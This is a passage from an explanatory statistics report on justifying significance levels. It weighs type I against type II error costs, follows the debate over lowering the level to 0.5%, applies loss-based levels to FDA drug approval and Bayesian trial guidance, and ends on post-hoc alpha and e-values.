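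If H0 is four times as probable as H1, the optimal α falls to 0.033 and β rises to 0.25. The same values are optimal if the hypotheses are equally probable but a type I error is four times as serious as a type II error, because the prior-loss ratio is 4 in both cases.

The same test produces different numbers of mistakes in the two cases. When H0 is true in 1,600 of the 2,000 studies, the test produces 52 false alarms and misses 101 effects. When H0 is true in 1,000 of them, it produces 33 false alarms and misses 252 effects. The psychologist accepts this larger total because most of the mistakes are missed effects, which are less serious than false alarms.

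For this design, 5% is the best level at a prior-loss ratio of about 2.4. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who made 80% power the standard target, had a ratio of 4 in mind because he thought a type I error about four times as serious as a type II error. At that ratio, an α of 5% and a β of 20% make the two expected losses equal, as in Lehmann's rule β = kα, but the sum of the losses is slightly lower at an α of 3.3%. The choice between the two levels matters little, since the weighted average error is 0.080 at 5% and 0.077 at 3.3%.

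The conventional 5% level does much worse when H1 is the more probable hypothesis. If H1 is true in four studies out of five, the optimal α is 25%, and using it reduces the psychologist's errors in 2,000 studies from 338 to 176. Sample size also matters, as it did for tests of an exact value. With 105 people in each group and equal weights, the optimal α is 4.7%, so a psychologist who can recruit that many has no reason to abandon 5%.

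### A lower level for everyone

In *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018), Daniel Benjamin and many co-authors, including James Berger, instead proposed lowering the common level to 0.5% for claims of new effects. They suggested calling results between 0.5% and 5% "suggestive".

"Redefine Statistical Significance" argued that a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence, as Berger and Sellke's bounds had shown, whereas a p-value of 0.005 can correspond to a Bayes factor of 14 to 26 in favour of H1. It also argued that too many significant findings are false when most of the effects researchers look for don't exist. Suppose there are ten true null hypotheses for every real effect, and power is 80%. Then 38% of significant results are false positives at the 5% level, but only 6% are at the 0.5% level. If real effects are as common as true null hypotheses, only 6% of significant results are false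 positives even at the 5% level, so the argument depends on the prior odds. It also doesn't account for missed effects.

In *Justify your alpha* (2018), Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, including Mayo and the statistician Andrew Grieve, replied that one arbitrary level should not replace another. They accepted that a single p-value near 0.05 is never strong evidence, but objected that the Bayes factors apply only to two-sided tests of an exact value. The odds of ten to one came from a model fitted to 73 psychology studies. Lakens and colleagues asked whether such odds are supposed to describe all hypotheses in science, those in one discipline or those of one researcher.

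They also pointed out that keeping 80% power at the 0.5% level takes 70% more participants, or about 109 per group instead of 64. This increase leaves less money for repeating other people's studies and most affects research into rare conditions or hard-to-reach groups.

Both sides used the results of a project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the original findings with p-values below 0.005, 23 out of 47 were replicated, compared with 11 out of 45 of those between 0.005 and 0.05. Lakens and colleagues observed that this difference has a p-value of 0.015, which is only "suggestive" by the proposal's own standard. They added that some of the weaker findings may have come from researchers who tried one analysis after another until p fell below 0.05. This reply is not very strong, because it is harder to push a p-value below 0.005 in this way, which counts in favour of the lower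 level.

They recommended dropping the term "statistically significant" and having researchers justify their choices before collecting data, including α, the assumed prior odds, the effect size of interest and the sample size. They endorsed no particular values.

The table compares the proposals for the design with 64 people per group. It shows the expected number of errors in 2,000 studies if all real effects are half a standard deviation and the two kinds of error are equally serious.

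| Odds that H0 is true | 10% level | 5% level | 0.5% level | Optimal level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 221 | 249 | 514 | 221 (α = 10%) |
| 4 to 1 | 208 | 159 | 212 | 153 (α = 3.3%) |
| 10 to 1 | 204 | 127 | 102 | 92 (α = 1.4%) |

With this design, the 0.5% level is better than the 5% level only if the prior-loss ratio is above about 7. Benjamin and colleagues therefore have a good case if they are right about the odds and researchers can't enlarge their samples. Their case is even stronger if a false claim does more harm than a missed effect. At even odds, however, the 0.5% level produces more than twice as many errors as the 5% level.

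Calculating a level for each study still requires someone to supply the odds and judge how serious each type of error is, and a wrong guess can give worse results than the conventional 5% level. The 10% level, which is optimal at even odds, is better than 5% only if the odds are below about 1.5 to 1. A psychologist who assumes even odds when the true odds are 4 to 1 makes 208 errors, 49 more than one who uses the 5% level.

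### Objections to the inputs

Mudge and colleagues used equal priors as the default, calling them the only rational assumption when reliable information is lacking. When Mudge presented the method on the *Journal of Ecology*'s blog, a reader named Geoffrey Brent replied with an example that bears on this default. Suppose that 1% of a million banknotes are forged and that the available tests satisfy α = 0.0001/β. Minimising the unweighted average of α and β sets both at 1% and produces about 10,000 errors. Allowing for the rarity of forgeries sets α at 0.1% and β at 10%, and produces about 2,000 errors.

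Brent also objected to the principle of indifference, which assigns a probability of 50% to life on Mars and also 50% to intelligent life on Mars. Together, these imply that any life there must be intelligent. Mudge replied that most users of significance tests can't specify priors, and that those who can should consider Bayesian methods. He said a user who rejects equal priors could still minimise the average to hedge between two errors of unknown frequency. That is a reasonable description of the method, but it means the chosen level can no longer be said to minimise the number of mistakes.

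The choice of effect size matters just as much. With 64 people per group and equal weights, the optimal level is 21% if the smallest effect that matters is 0.3 standard deviations, 10% if it is 0.5, and 1.7% if it is 0.8. A p-value of 0.05 is therefore significant for the first two effect sizes but not the third. Mudge and colleagues admit that researchers often have no objective basis for choosing one, and suggest reporting results for a small, a medium and a large effect. They add that a fixed 5% level also determines which effects a study is likely to detect, without anyone having considered it.

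Grieve found an even larger difference in his 2024 review, *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*. His example, a trial of a drug for restless legs, also has 64 patients per group and a hoped-for effect of half a standard deviation, and it treats a type I error as three times as serious as a type II error. If the choice is between no effect and exactly the hoped-for effect, the optimal one-sided level is 3.6%. If it is between "no better than placebo" and "better than placebo", with a wide prior centred on the hoped-for effect, the optimal level is 27.5%. The second version puts no lump of probability on zero, so with the same 3-to-1 weighting, H0 is worth rejecting whenever the one-sided p-value is below roughly one in four. The researcher therefore has to decide what question the test should answer before weighing the two errors to set a level.

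The costs of errors are difficult to state, and Mudge and colleagues leave the methods for finding them to each field. Where no one can state a cost, they suggest that the people affected might agree on a ratio. In medicine, researchers have derived costs from the burden of disease. It is easier to work out which ratio a conventional design already implies, as Grieve (2015) did in *How to test hypotheses if you must*. For a one-sided test of normal data, the ratio follows from the same cut-off formula as for the two instruments. An α of 2.5% with a power of 90% implies a ratio of 3. If the researchers enlarge the study until its power is 95% and keep the same α, the implied ratio falls to 1.76, although their view of the harm of a false claim has not changed. The calculation cannot show which ratio is right, but researchers may find it easier to judge whether 3 is too high than to choose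 a ratio with no starting point.

Grieve also argued that the procedure leads directly to Bayesian methods, although Mudge and colleagues proposed it to repair ordinary significance tests. Because the optimal test depends on the data only through the likelihood ratio, the plan for ending the study does not affect the decision. Suppose nine of 12 patients recover, and the recovery rate is 50% under H0 and 75% under H1. The p-value is 0.073 if the researcher planned to treat 12 patients, and 0.033 if the plan was to continue until three had failed to recover. The likelihood ratio is 4.8 in both cases. With a cost ratio of 3, the optimal levels for the two plans are 7.3% and 5.5%, and the researcher rejects H0 under both. Statisticians who think the stopping plan should affect the conclusion have a reason not to use the procedure.

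A more practical worry is that researchers could choose inputs to suit themselves. Jeremy Fox, another reader of Mudge's post, could easily imagine them arguing for a lenient level to make up for a badly designed study. Someone else replied that the method leaves less room for manoeuvre because it gives only one optimal level, which is true once the inputs are fixed. But a psychologist with 64 people per group and a p-value of 0.08 has a significant result if false positives and false negatives are treated as equally serious, and an insignificant one if false positives are treated as four times as serious. The psychologist could probably defend either choice.

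Mudge and colleagues require the user to choose the critical effect before the study and to report it along with the cost ratio, α, β and the average error. A reader can then discount a "significant" result if the average error is 44%. They also point out that researchers can manipulate a test with a fixed level by collecting a very large sample if they want a significant result, or a small one if they don't. However, their own procedure calculates α after the data are collected, using the observed spread. Lakens and colleagues offer better protection by asking researchers to justify the level beforehand, ideally in a plan that a journal reviews before the study begins.

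### Testing at several levels at once

Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, proposes testing a hypothesis at several levels instead of searching for a single best one. The researcher chooses the levels in advance and reports which of them the result passes. Results that pass stricter levels lead to larger actions. For example, a health service might offer a treatment in a few regions if the result is significant at 5%, and everywhere if it is significant at 0.1%.

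One of Aisbett's examples is a Covid drug that costs $707 per patient, while a hospital stay costs $40,000. The drug pays for itself if it lowers the risk of hospitalisation or death by at least 1.8 percentage points. The trials have 1,000 patients in each group, and the table gives the expected cost of errors in dollars per patient.

| Reduction in risk if the drug is worthwhile | Share of trials with a worthwhile drug | 25% level | 5% level | 0.1% level | All three levels | Optimal level |
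|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 50% | 166.5 | 143.5 | 146.1 | 149.5 | 143.2 |
| 2.5 points | 10% | 174.7 | 57.0 | 29.8 | 65.2 | 29.3 |
| 5 points | 50% | 98.4 | 108.1 | 452.5 | 301.2 | 77.5 |
| 5 points | 10% | 161.1 | 49.9 | 91.1 | 95.5 | 45.8 |

Aisbett shows that if the ratio between the two costs is the same at every level, the cost of testing at all of them is a weighted average of the costs of testing at each. Testing at all the levels therefore never costs less than testing at the best one, but it always costs less than testing at the worst, which protects a researcher who has misjudged the situation. A researcher who expected the second row would choose a level near 0.1%. If the third row turned out to be true, the errors would cost about 450 dollars per patient instead of 301.

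However, the plain 5% level has a lower cost than the combination in all four rows, and in all four of Aisbett's scenarios where the drug's effect varies continuously. Further simulations compare the combination with fixed levels of 25% and 2.5%, and it does better in some of them. Aisbett claims only that the combination gives adequate results, and suggests calculating the optimal level under a range of plausible assumptions, then testing at the lowest and highest of these levels. This would leave out levels that are badly wrong on every assumption, but it requires the estimates of costs and priors that the method was meant to avoid.

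### Whether researchers justify their levels

Few researchers seem to have taken up any of these methods, though the evidence is two specialists' impressions rather than counts of published papers. Aisbett wrote in 2024 that researchers had not widely adopted optimisation, probably because costs are hard to estimate and defend, and because it is unclear which group of studies should supply the priors. Grieve's review of the same year said that the underlying ideas were more than 60 years old, but that until recently people had not used them in drug development or in medical research more generally.

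The psychologist Stephen Benning, a co-author of the reply to Benjamin and colleagues, did set out his reasons in *How to justify your alpha step by step* (2018). He starts from the goals of the four kinds of study that his laboratory runs. He still reports exact p-values whenever he can, so that readers who prefer a different level can apply it.

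## Approving new drugs

A drug regulator has to make one decision for everybody, whereas readers of a psychology paper can apply their own significance level to the published p-value. The US regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants to sell a drug, known as the sponsor, usually tests it in a randomized trial, where chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo or the standard treatment. H0 is that the drug has no benefit. The sponsor normally has to reject H0 at a one-sided level of 2.5%, the upper tail of a two-sided 5% test, regardless of how serious the disease is. It normally plans the trial to have a power of 80% or 90%.

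A type I error puts a useless drug on the market. Patients pay for it, suffer its side effects and may give up a better treatment. A type II error deprives patients of a drug that would have helped them. The first error is easier to see, because doctors can trace injuries to a drug but can't identify the people a rejected drug would have saved. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) argues that the FDA gives far too much weight to errors of commission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. If so, a strict significance level may reflect the agency's losses more than the patients'.

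### Weighing the disease against the side effects

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated a separate significance level for each of 25 deadly diseases, based on the harm that each type of error does to patients. They used a model from an earlier working paper with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015). The model assumes that the FDA approves a drug whenever its trial result is statistically significant, and it has five parts.

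1. The trial has n patients in each of two groups. Under H0, the drug does nothing except cause side effects. Under H1, it improves the average outcome by one eighth of a standard deviation.
2. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of one half. This matches the principle of "equipoise", under which experts should be genuinely unsure whether a treatment works before they test it on people.
3. The losses come from a study of the burden of disease in the US in 2010. The severity of a disease is the number of deaths it causes plus the years that people live with disability because of it, divided by the number of people who have it or died from it. A year with mild anaemia counts as 0.005 and a death as 1. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. This figure is L1, the loss per patient from rejecting an effective drug. The same calculation for the adverse effects of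 medical treatment gives 0.07, which serves as L0 for every drug.
4. The trial itself also does harm. If the drug is useless, the n patients who take it suffer its side effects. If the drug works, each additional patient per group delays it for everyone, at a cost of 0.004% of the loss from rejecting it. A trial with 1,000 patients per group therefore costs 4% of that loss.
5. If N people have the disease, the expected loss is

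π0L0(Nα + n) + π1L1N(β + γn),

where γ is 0.00004. A computer looks for the sample size and the cut-off that together make this as small as possible.

According to the working paper, the best test for any given sample size is the Bayes solution for two simple hypotheses. With equal priors, its threshold is L0/L1, which is about 0.1 for pancreatic cancer and 1.4 for prostate cancer.

| Disease | People affected in the US | Severity | Patients per group | Optimal α |
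|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 290,000 | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Respiratory syncytial virus pneumonia | 15,000 | 0.07 | 1,491 | 4.5% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 8.9 million | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 32 million | 0.06 | 2,343 | 1.5% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

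The optimal level is above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for the other five. Severity explains most of the differences, but the number of patients matters too. The viral pneumonia in the table is about as severe as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, yet its level is three times as high. So few people have it that a very large trial isn't worth the harm, and a smaller trial has to allow more errors.

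Isakov and colleagues revised their figures slightly between the working paper and the journal version, from 27.9% to a range of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and from 1.2% to a range of 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. They still conclude that 2.5% is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

### How far one input moves the level

With a threshold of 0.1, the FDA would approve a pancreatic cancer drug even if the data were almost ten times as probable for a useless drug as for an effective one. In the optimal trial, an effective drug would produce a result 2.8 standard errors above zero on average, but the FDA would approve any drug with a result more than 0.59 standard errors above zero. Even this trial is hard to justify under the model's inputs, because approving every pancreatic cancer drug untested would do only about 13% more expected harm.

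This follows largely from the assumption that half of the drugs work. The next table shows the best design for pancreatic cancer when only that prior is changed.

| Prior probability that the drug works | Optimal α | Patients per group | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27.9% | 1,027 | 98.8% |
| 35% | 14% | 1,340 | 98.4% |
| 25% | 9% | 1,500 | 98.1% |
| 10% | 4% | 1,670 | 96.8% |

If only one drug in ten works, the level is close to the conventional one, even for a disease this deadly.

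The loss assigned to a type II error is also questionable. Montazerhodjat and Lo set L1 equal to the severity of the disease, which in effect assumes that an effective drug removes the whole burden, although it improves the average outcome by only an eighth of a standard deviation. The optimal level for pancreatic cancer would be 13% if an effective drug removed half of the burden, and 3.6% if it removed a tenth. The model gives good reason to raise the level with the severity of the disease, but its figure of 27.9% is only as reliable as these two inputs.

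### Ten cancer trials

Some of the same researchers later applied the method to ten large trials run by the Alliance for Clinical Trials in Oncology, a group funded by the US National Cancer Institute, and changed several inputs. They assumed that a new drug had a 35% chance of working, based on past cancer trials. An effective drug would lengthen the life of a patient with late-stage cancer by 30%, up to a limit of two and a half years. An ineffective one would shorten life by two months on average, add to the burden of illness, and stay on the market for ten years before anyone noticed it didn't work.

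| Cancer | Actual trial: patients and α | Optimal trial: patients and α |
|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma (a brain cancer) | 400, 5% | 104, 47.5% |
| Small-cell lung cancer | 640, 2.5% | 266, 31.9% |
| Bladder cancer | 500, 2.5% | 212, 21.1% |
| Advanced prostate cancer | 1,224, 2.5% | 676, 20.4% |
| Stage III colon cancer | 2,500, 2.5% | 2,232, 2.3% |
| Early prostate cancer | 464, 2.5% | 418, 0.9% |

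Seven of the ten optimal levels were above 10% and the other three were below 2.5%. The two prostate trials show that a single level for each disease is still too coarse. The working paper's 1.2% for prostate cancer suits men with an early tumour, but men with advanced disease would lose far less from a useless drug and more from waiting.

The planners of the glioblastoma trial had already doubled the usual level because the disease is rare and its outlook poor. Going from 5% to 47.5% is a much bigger increase. If 35% of candidate drugs work and the power is 90%, about 9% of the drugs that pass at the 5% level are useless, compared with about half at the 47.5% level. A dying patient might still want to try one, but the patient and the doctor would learn little from the approval about whether the drug works. The calculation behind the 47.5% level also leaves out drug prices, and the researchers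 accept that including them might lower the level.

These levels are no more stable than the earlier ones. When the researchers lowered the assumed chance that a brain cancer drug works from 35% to 20%, the optimal level fell from 48% to 19%. When they assumed that useless drugs do no harm, the best policy was to approve most drugs after very little testing. They also capped the power at 90% for practical reasons, and all ten optimal designs have exactly that power. The 2015 model gave a level of 9.9% for brain cancers as a group, while the later model gave 47.9% for late-stage disease. Both models give deadly cancers a more lenient level than mild ones, but they are little help to a regulator who wants an actual figure for brain cancer.

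### What heart-failure patients would accept

Burden-of-disease figures don't measure how patients would trade a risk for a benefit. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) takes its losses from a survey of people with heart failure. Respondents chose between hypothetical devices that differed in their risks of death and complications and in how much they extended life. These choices revealed how much risk respondents would accept for a given benefit.

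The trial, also imaginary, had 600 patients per group, followed them for 40 months, and counted deaths and hospital stays for heart failure. An effective device gave the patient an extra year of life, though with marked limits on physical activity. Effective or not, the device raised the risk of death within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and the risk of complications by 10 points. Each hypothesis had a prior probability of one half.

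With these preferences, approving a useless device was 3.5 times as bad as rejecting an effective one. The optimal significance level was 3.2%, which gave a power of 83%, compared with 80% at the 2.5% level. Moving from 2.5% to 3.2% reduces the patients' expected loss by less than 2%.

That agreement with the convention is sensitive to small changes in the device's harms. The loss from rejecting an effective device is its benefit minus its harms, and a ratio of 3.5 means that the harms cancel almost four fifths of the benefit. If the device were slightly riskier, patients would lose very little from its rejection.

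| Increase in the risk of complications | L0/L1 | Optimal α |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.05 | 7.7% |
| 7.5 points | 1.82 | 5.3% |
| 10 points | 3.52 | 3.2% |
| 12.5 points | 10.3 | 1.3% |
| 15 points | none | reject without a trial |

The patients also disagreed. For a group that tolerated more risk, many of whom already had a cardiac device, the optimal significance level was 9.4%. Testing at 2.5% would raise this group's expected loss by about half. A more cautious group would not want the device even if it worked, so the best policy for them was to reject it without a trial. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that a regulator could weight such groups by their size. But cautious patients can decline an approved device, which is a reason to give more weight to the people who would use it, provided that the others understand how uncertain its benefit is.

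### What the FDA's draft guidance permits

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) sets out when a sponsor may base its main conclusion about a drug on Bayesian methods. The FDA had promised the industry this guidance in an agreement over the fees companies pay for reviews. It issued the draft for comment, marked "not for implementation", and even final guidance of this kind is only a recommendation.

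Under the draft, a Bayesian trial usually succeeds if

Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability, given the data and the prior. The FDA lists three ways to choose a and c.

- **Calibration to the type I error rate.** For a test of whether the drug is better than the comparison treatment, a is zero, and the sponsor sets c so that a useless drug succeeds at most 2.5% of the time.
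- **Direct use of the posterior probability.** If the prior is an accurate summary of what people knew before the trial, a posterior probability of 98% leaves a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective. The sponsor and the FDA then ask whether a chance of that size is small enough in the particular case.
- **Benefits, risks and losses.** The criterion can take account of a drug's dangers, the seriousness of the disease and the other treatments available. It can also minimize the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one.

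The first approach keeps the conventional level and changes only the calculation. In the simplest trials, with a very vague prior, the posterior probability that the drug is no better equals the one-sided p-value, so this approach sets c at 97.5%. According to Berry Consultants, a firm that designs Bayesian trials, most Bayesian trials submitted to the FDA so far have used this approach. The FDA says it may be appropriate when Bayesian methods are used to run a complicated adaptive design, one that changes as results come in, and when the prior contains no relevant information.

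The draft drops the requirement when the sponsor and the FDA agree that a design doesn't need it. That will mostly happen when the prior includes ("borrows") information from outside the trial. The FDA had already accepted borrowing for Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that it approved in 2022. The main trial used a Bayesian model that included data from an earlier trial. Sponsors have most often proposed informative priors for children's medicines and rare diseases, where there are few patients to recruit.

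Borrowing from an earlier trial can push the false positive rate above a 2.5% ceiling. Suppose an earlier trial put a drug's effect 2 standard errors above zero, and the sponsor uses that result as the prior for a new trial of the same size, with c at 97.5%. The new trial then needs a result only 0.77 standard errors above zero to succeed, and 22% of useless drugs would reach that. If each earlier patient counts half as much as a new one, the figure is 8%. To bring it back to 2.5%, the sponsor would have to raise c until the earlier trial no longer helped. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026), in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, argue that α loses its meaning as a design target here, because it is calculated as if the drug had no effect, even though the earlier evidence suggests otherwise.

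Their argument is sound if the earlier evidence is a fair sample. But sponsors tend to take a drug into a large trial because it did well in a small one, and some of those early successes are due to luck. The FDA tries to guard against this by having sponsors fix and justify the prior before the trial, search for all relevant evidence, including unfavourable evidence, and usually give outside data less weight than new data. Sponsors should also simulate what happens if the prior is wrong, including the case where the drug does nothing for the patients in the new trial. Two other quantities then replace α and power: the probability of success averaged over a prior, and the proportion of successful trials in which the drug works.

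The third approach amounts to the Bayes solution. If approving an ineffective drug always causes the same loss, L0, and rejecting an effective one always causes the same loss, L1, the FDA should approve a drug when the probability that it works exceeds L0/(L0 + L1). A requirement of 97.5% implies that L0 is 39 times L1, as in the one-sided test of a mean. With the losses that Montazerhodjat and Lo used, the threshold c would be 58% for prostate cancer and 9% for pancreatic cancer. The draft gives no such figures and covers the use of losses in a single paragraph. Witold Więcek (2026) welcomed that paragraph in a blog post but found it hard to imagine anyone designing a trial from it.

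Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek called the change on informative priors a major break with the past. They describe the FDA as still insisting on type I error control when the prior is noninformative, but the draft says only that calibration "may be" appropriate or useful. Their comment appeared in March 2026, when the guidance was still a draft, and the same medical journal printed two other comments. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (Gelman, 2026) summarizes both. Jack Lee, Frank Harrell, Lisa LaVange and David Spiegelhalter supported the draft. Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd feared that priors chosen by sponsors would make trials less objective, and that conclusions would depend on assumptions nobody can check. Gelman replied that a prior is based on evidence too, but agreed that sponsors should also report the result without the prior.

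European regulators are moving more slowly. A reader of Więcek's post noted that the European Medicines Agency plans to finish a paper on the subject in June 2028 and still treats Bayesian inference as needing special justification.

### The case for a fixed public level

Sponsors choose which drugs to test, know more about them than the regulator does, and profit from approval whether or not the drug works. The quality of the drugs tested can therefore depend on the regulator's rule, although this report has so far treated it as independent of the rule, like the quality of a batch of lamps. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, gives this as the reason for having a significance level at all.

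Suppose a trial costs C and approval is worth V to the sponsor. A sponsor who knows that a drug is useless will pass the test with probability α, so the trial is worth running only if αV is greater than C. The regulator can keep all such sponsors away by setting

α = C/V.

If a trial costs 30 million dollars and approval is worth 200 million, a level of 15% is enough. Tetenov estimates about the same level for an average large trial. The regulator doesn't need a prior for the quality of the drugs. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, shows that this level is "minimax", meaning it gives the regulator the best guarantee against the worst case. In slides for Cemmap, a research centre in London, Tetenov adds that such caution is reasonable if there could be many bad proposals.

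This is a problem for levels based only on the disease. At a level of 27.9%, the sponsor in the example could spend 30 million dollars on a useless drug and expect to receive 56 million. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) explains that a lower standard of evidence generally encourages companies to run more trials of drugs that are less likely to work. The prior probability of one half would then be too high. If weak candidates reduced it to 10%, the best level for pancreatic cancer would fall from 27.9% to 4%, as the earlier table shows. The researchers who re-analysed the cancer trials recognized this danger and suggested that drugs approved at such lenient levels should get only a temporary licence, which would expire unless further data confirmed that the drug works.

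A fixed level also leaves less to argue about. Every sponsor has reason to claim that its drug is promising and that the disease is terrible. A company with good statisticians could use either claim to get a more lenient threshold, whereas a 2.5% rule applies equally to all companies. Trials take years and are expensive, so sponsors also want to know the standard before they start. A commenter on Więcek's post expected the FDA to struggle to treat sponsors consistently if it had to agree on priors and losses with each of them, because reviewers change and have different priors.

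These are good reasons for a public rule that is set in advance and that the sponsor can't change, but they don't justify 2.5% in particular, or even a single level for all drugs. In Tetenov's formula, 2.5% is right when approval is worth 40 times the cost of the trial. A drug worth 3 billion dollars after a 30-million-dollar trial needs a level of 1%. The conventional level is therefore too lenient to deter sponsors of useless drugs with the largest markets, though it is stricter than deterrence requires for an average drug. The estimates also vary. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Chen, Hossain and Chen (2025) study a regulator who chooses a p-value threshold to balance false positives and false negatives, knowing that sponsors will respond to it. They compared their model with approvals in three groups of drugs and found that a threshold of 0.05 fitted the median revenues well.

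The formula is designed to deter sponsors who know their drug is useless, but it ignores how much patients lose when an effective drug fails to win approval. These considerations can conflict for a deadly disease, since a drug that patients need enough to justify a looser threshold may also command a high price, which calls for a stricter one to deter sponsors.

### The Bayesian answer, and who would set the losses

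A Bayesian can accept all of this and account for the sponsors' behaviour by using the prior that will hold once they have adjusted to the level. A regulator can learn something about that prior from sponsors' willingness to pay for a trial. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) studies a company with a private prior and a regulator who has to decide from the results. In the example above, with a level of 2.5% and 90% power, a sponsor who expects to make money must give the drug at least a 14% chance of working. If sponsors' beliefs are accurate, at most 14% of the drugs that pass are useless. At a level of 27.9%, sponsors would test anything, so the regulator would learn nothing from their decision to run a trial.

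Priors and losses can also be public and fixed. The FDA could publish a table of levels by disease and stage, with the reasons for each, and revise it every few years. Sponsors would know the standard before planning a trial and could not dispute it any more than they can dispute 2.5%. Sponsors also need not choose the prior. One reader of Gelman's post said that letting a drug company choose it would be a conflict of interest, and thought the agency's own staff should be able to specify one. Gelman thought sponsors could propose a prior if they had to justify it, since they already choose the model for the data and the effect size used to set the sample size. Another reader pointed out that an analysis meant to convince the FDA has to use a prior that the FDA accepts.

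The present rule is also less fixed than its defenders suggest. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention two drugs that the FDA approved for patients with few or no alternatives, despite disputed evidence that the drugs worked: eteplirsen for a muscle-wasting disease in 2016 and aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease in 2021. Gelman and colleagues cite a survey of 912 applications to the FDA, which found that the agency approved some drugs on a second review because it had reinterpreted the old evidence, without any new evidence. The UCLA Anderson Review, a business school magazine, credits this discretion with extending lives, but also calls it potentially unfair. Interested parties can therefore already influence the standard through lobbying and appeals, without anyone stating what losses would justify an exception. A published table would at least make the exceptions visible, and would be harder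 to influence than a judgement made after the results are known.

Someone would still have to estimate the costs in the table. Burden-of-disease statistics are the hardest to manipulate, but they measure how bad a disease is, not how much a drug would relieve it. The cancer researchers proposed that an advisory board of patients, carers, doctors, regulators, policymakers and drug company executives estimate the cost of each error. Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly suggest "calibration advisory panels" that would include patient groups and advise the regulator, along with surveys like their own. Both proposals would give patients a say, which they don't have under the 2.5% rule, but would also give one to people with money at stake. Device makers and the FDA funded the heart-failure study, and several of its authors worked for those companies.

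Companies can supply facts about risks and costs, but they shouldn't help decide how bad approving a useless drug is compared with missing a cure. Surveys of patients are better evidence on that question, as long as the regulator commissions them before it knows which products they will affect. The regulator isn't neutral either, if Viscusi and Zeckhauser are right that it fears blame for approving harmful drugs more than for failing to approve good ones. That is a reason for the FDA to publish the ratio of losses behind each significance level, so that legislators and patients can challenge it. Anyone who wants that ratio now has to work it out from α and the power, as Grieve did.

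## Choosing the level after seeing the data

A regulator can insist on a level set before the trial, but people who use the result later often face a decision that nobody had planned for. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) gives the example of a vaccine trial in a pandemic. Under H0, the vaccine prevents at most 30% of cases, and under H1 at least 50%. The health authority plans to test at 5% and, if the trial rejects H0, to vaccinate everyone over 60. The p-value turns out to be far below 0.05. But the virus is spreading faster than expected, so officials consider vaccinating everyone over 40 instead, which would do more good if the vaccine works and waste more if it doesn't. For that decision they would have wanted a stricter level, perhaps 1%. The p-value is small enough to reject H0 at that level too, so they might act as if they had planned to test at 1%, even though they chose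 that level after seeing the data.

### Why the classical guarantee fails

When an analyst chooses the significance level after seeing the p-value, α's limit on false rejections no longer holds. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, considers an analyst who claims significance at 1% when p is at most 0.01, and at 5% when p is between 0.01 and 0.05. With continuous data, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely if H0 is true. In 1,000 tests of true null hypotheses, the analyst therefore makes about 10 false rejections at the 1% level and 40 at the 5% level.

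To add up errors made at different levels, Koning divides each false rejection by the level claimed. A false rejection at 5% counts as 1/0.05, or 20, and one at 1% counts as 100. If the analyst fixes α in advance, the expected count per test is at most α × 1/α, which is 1. For the analyst who looks first, it is

0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8.

We can also read these counts as losses. Suppose that vaccinating the over-60s with a useless vaccine causes a loss of 20 units, and vaccinating the over-40s with it causes a loss of 100. Testing at 5% for the first decision, or at 1% for the second, keeps the expected loss from a useless vaccine at 1 unit. If the p-value determines which decision the officials take, the expected loss is 1.8 units. If an analyst always claims the smallest level at which the test rejects, which is the p-value itself, the expected count is infinite, because tiny p-values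 are rare but add so much to the count.

The guarantee fails only if the data influence the level. In another of Grünwald's examples, a company reads two 15-year-old studies of a medicine, both of which rejected "no effect" at 5% with p-values below 0.01. The medicine was too expensive to produce at the time, but a technical breakthrough has since made it cheap enough that a rejection at 1% would justify going ahead. Grünwald considers it unsafe to act on these p-values. That is too strict if the breakthrough had nothing to do with the results, because a level chosen independently of the data carries the same guarantee as one fixed in advance. But the company may have worked on cheaper production because the early results looked so strong, and an outsider usually can't tell whether it did.

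### E-values

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when H0 is true. Large values count against H0, and a test at level α rejects H0 when e is at least 1/α, which is 20 for a level of 5% and 100 for 1%. For two simple hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is an e-value, because its expected value under H0 is

Σ f0(x) · f1(x)/f0(x) = Σ f1(x) = 1.

In the doctor's blood test, for example, a healthy patient gets a ratio of 20, 7.5, 1.67, 0.5 or 0.2, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.04, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50 respectively, so the average ratio is 1.

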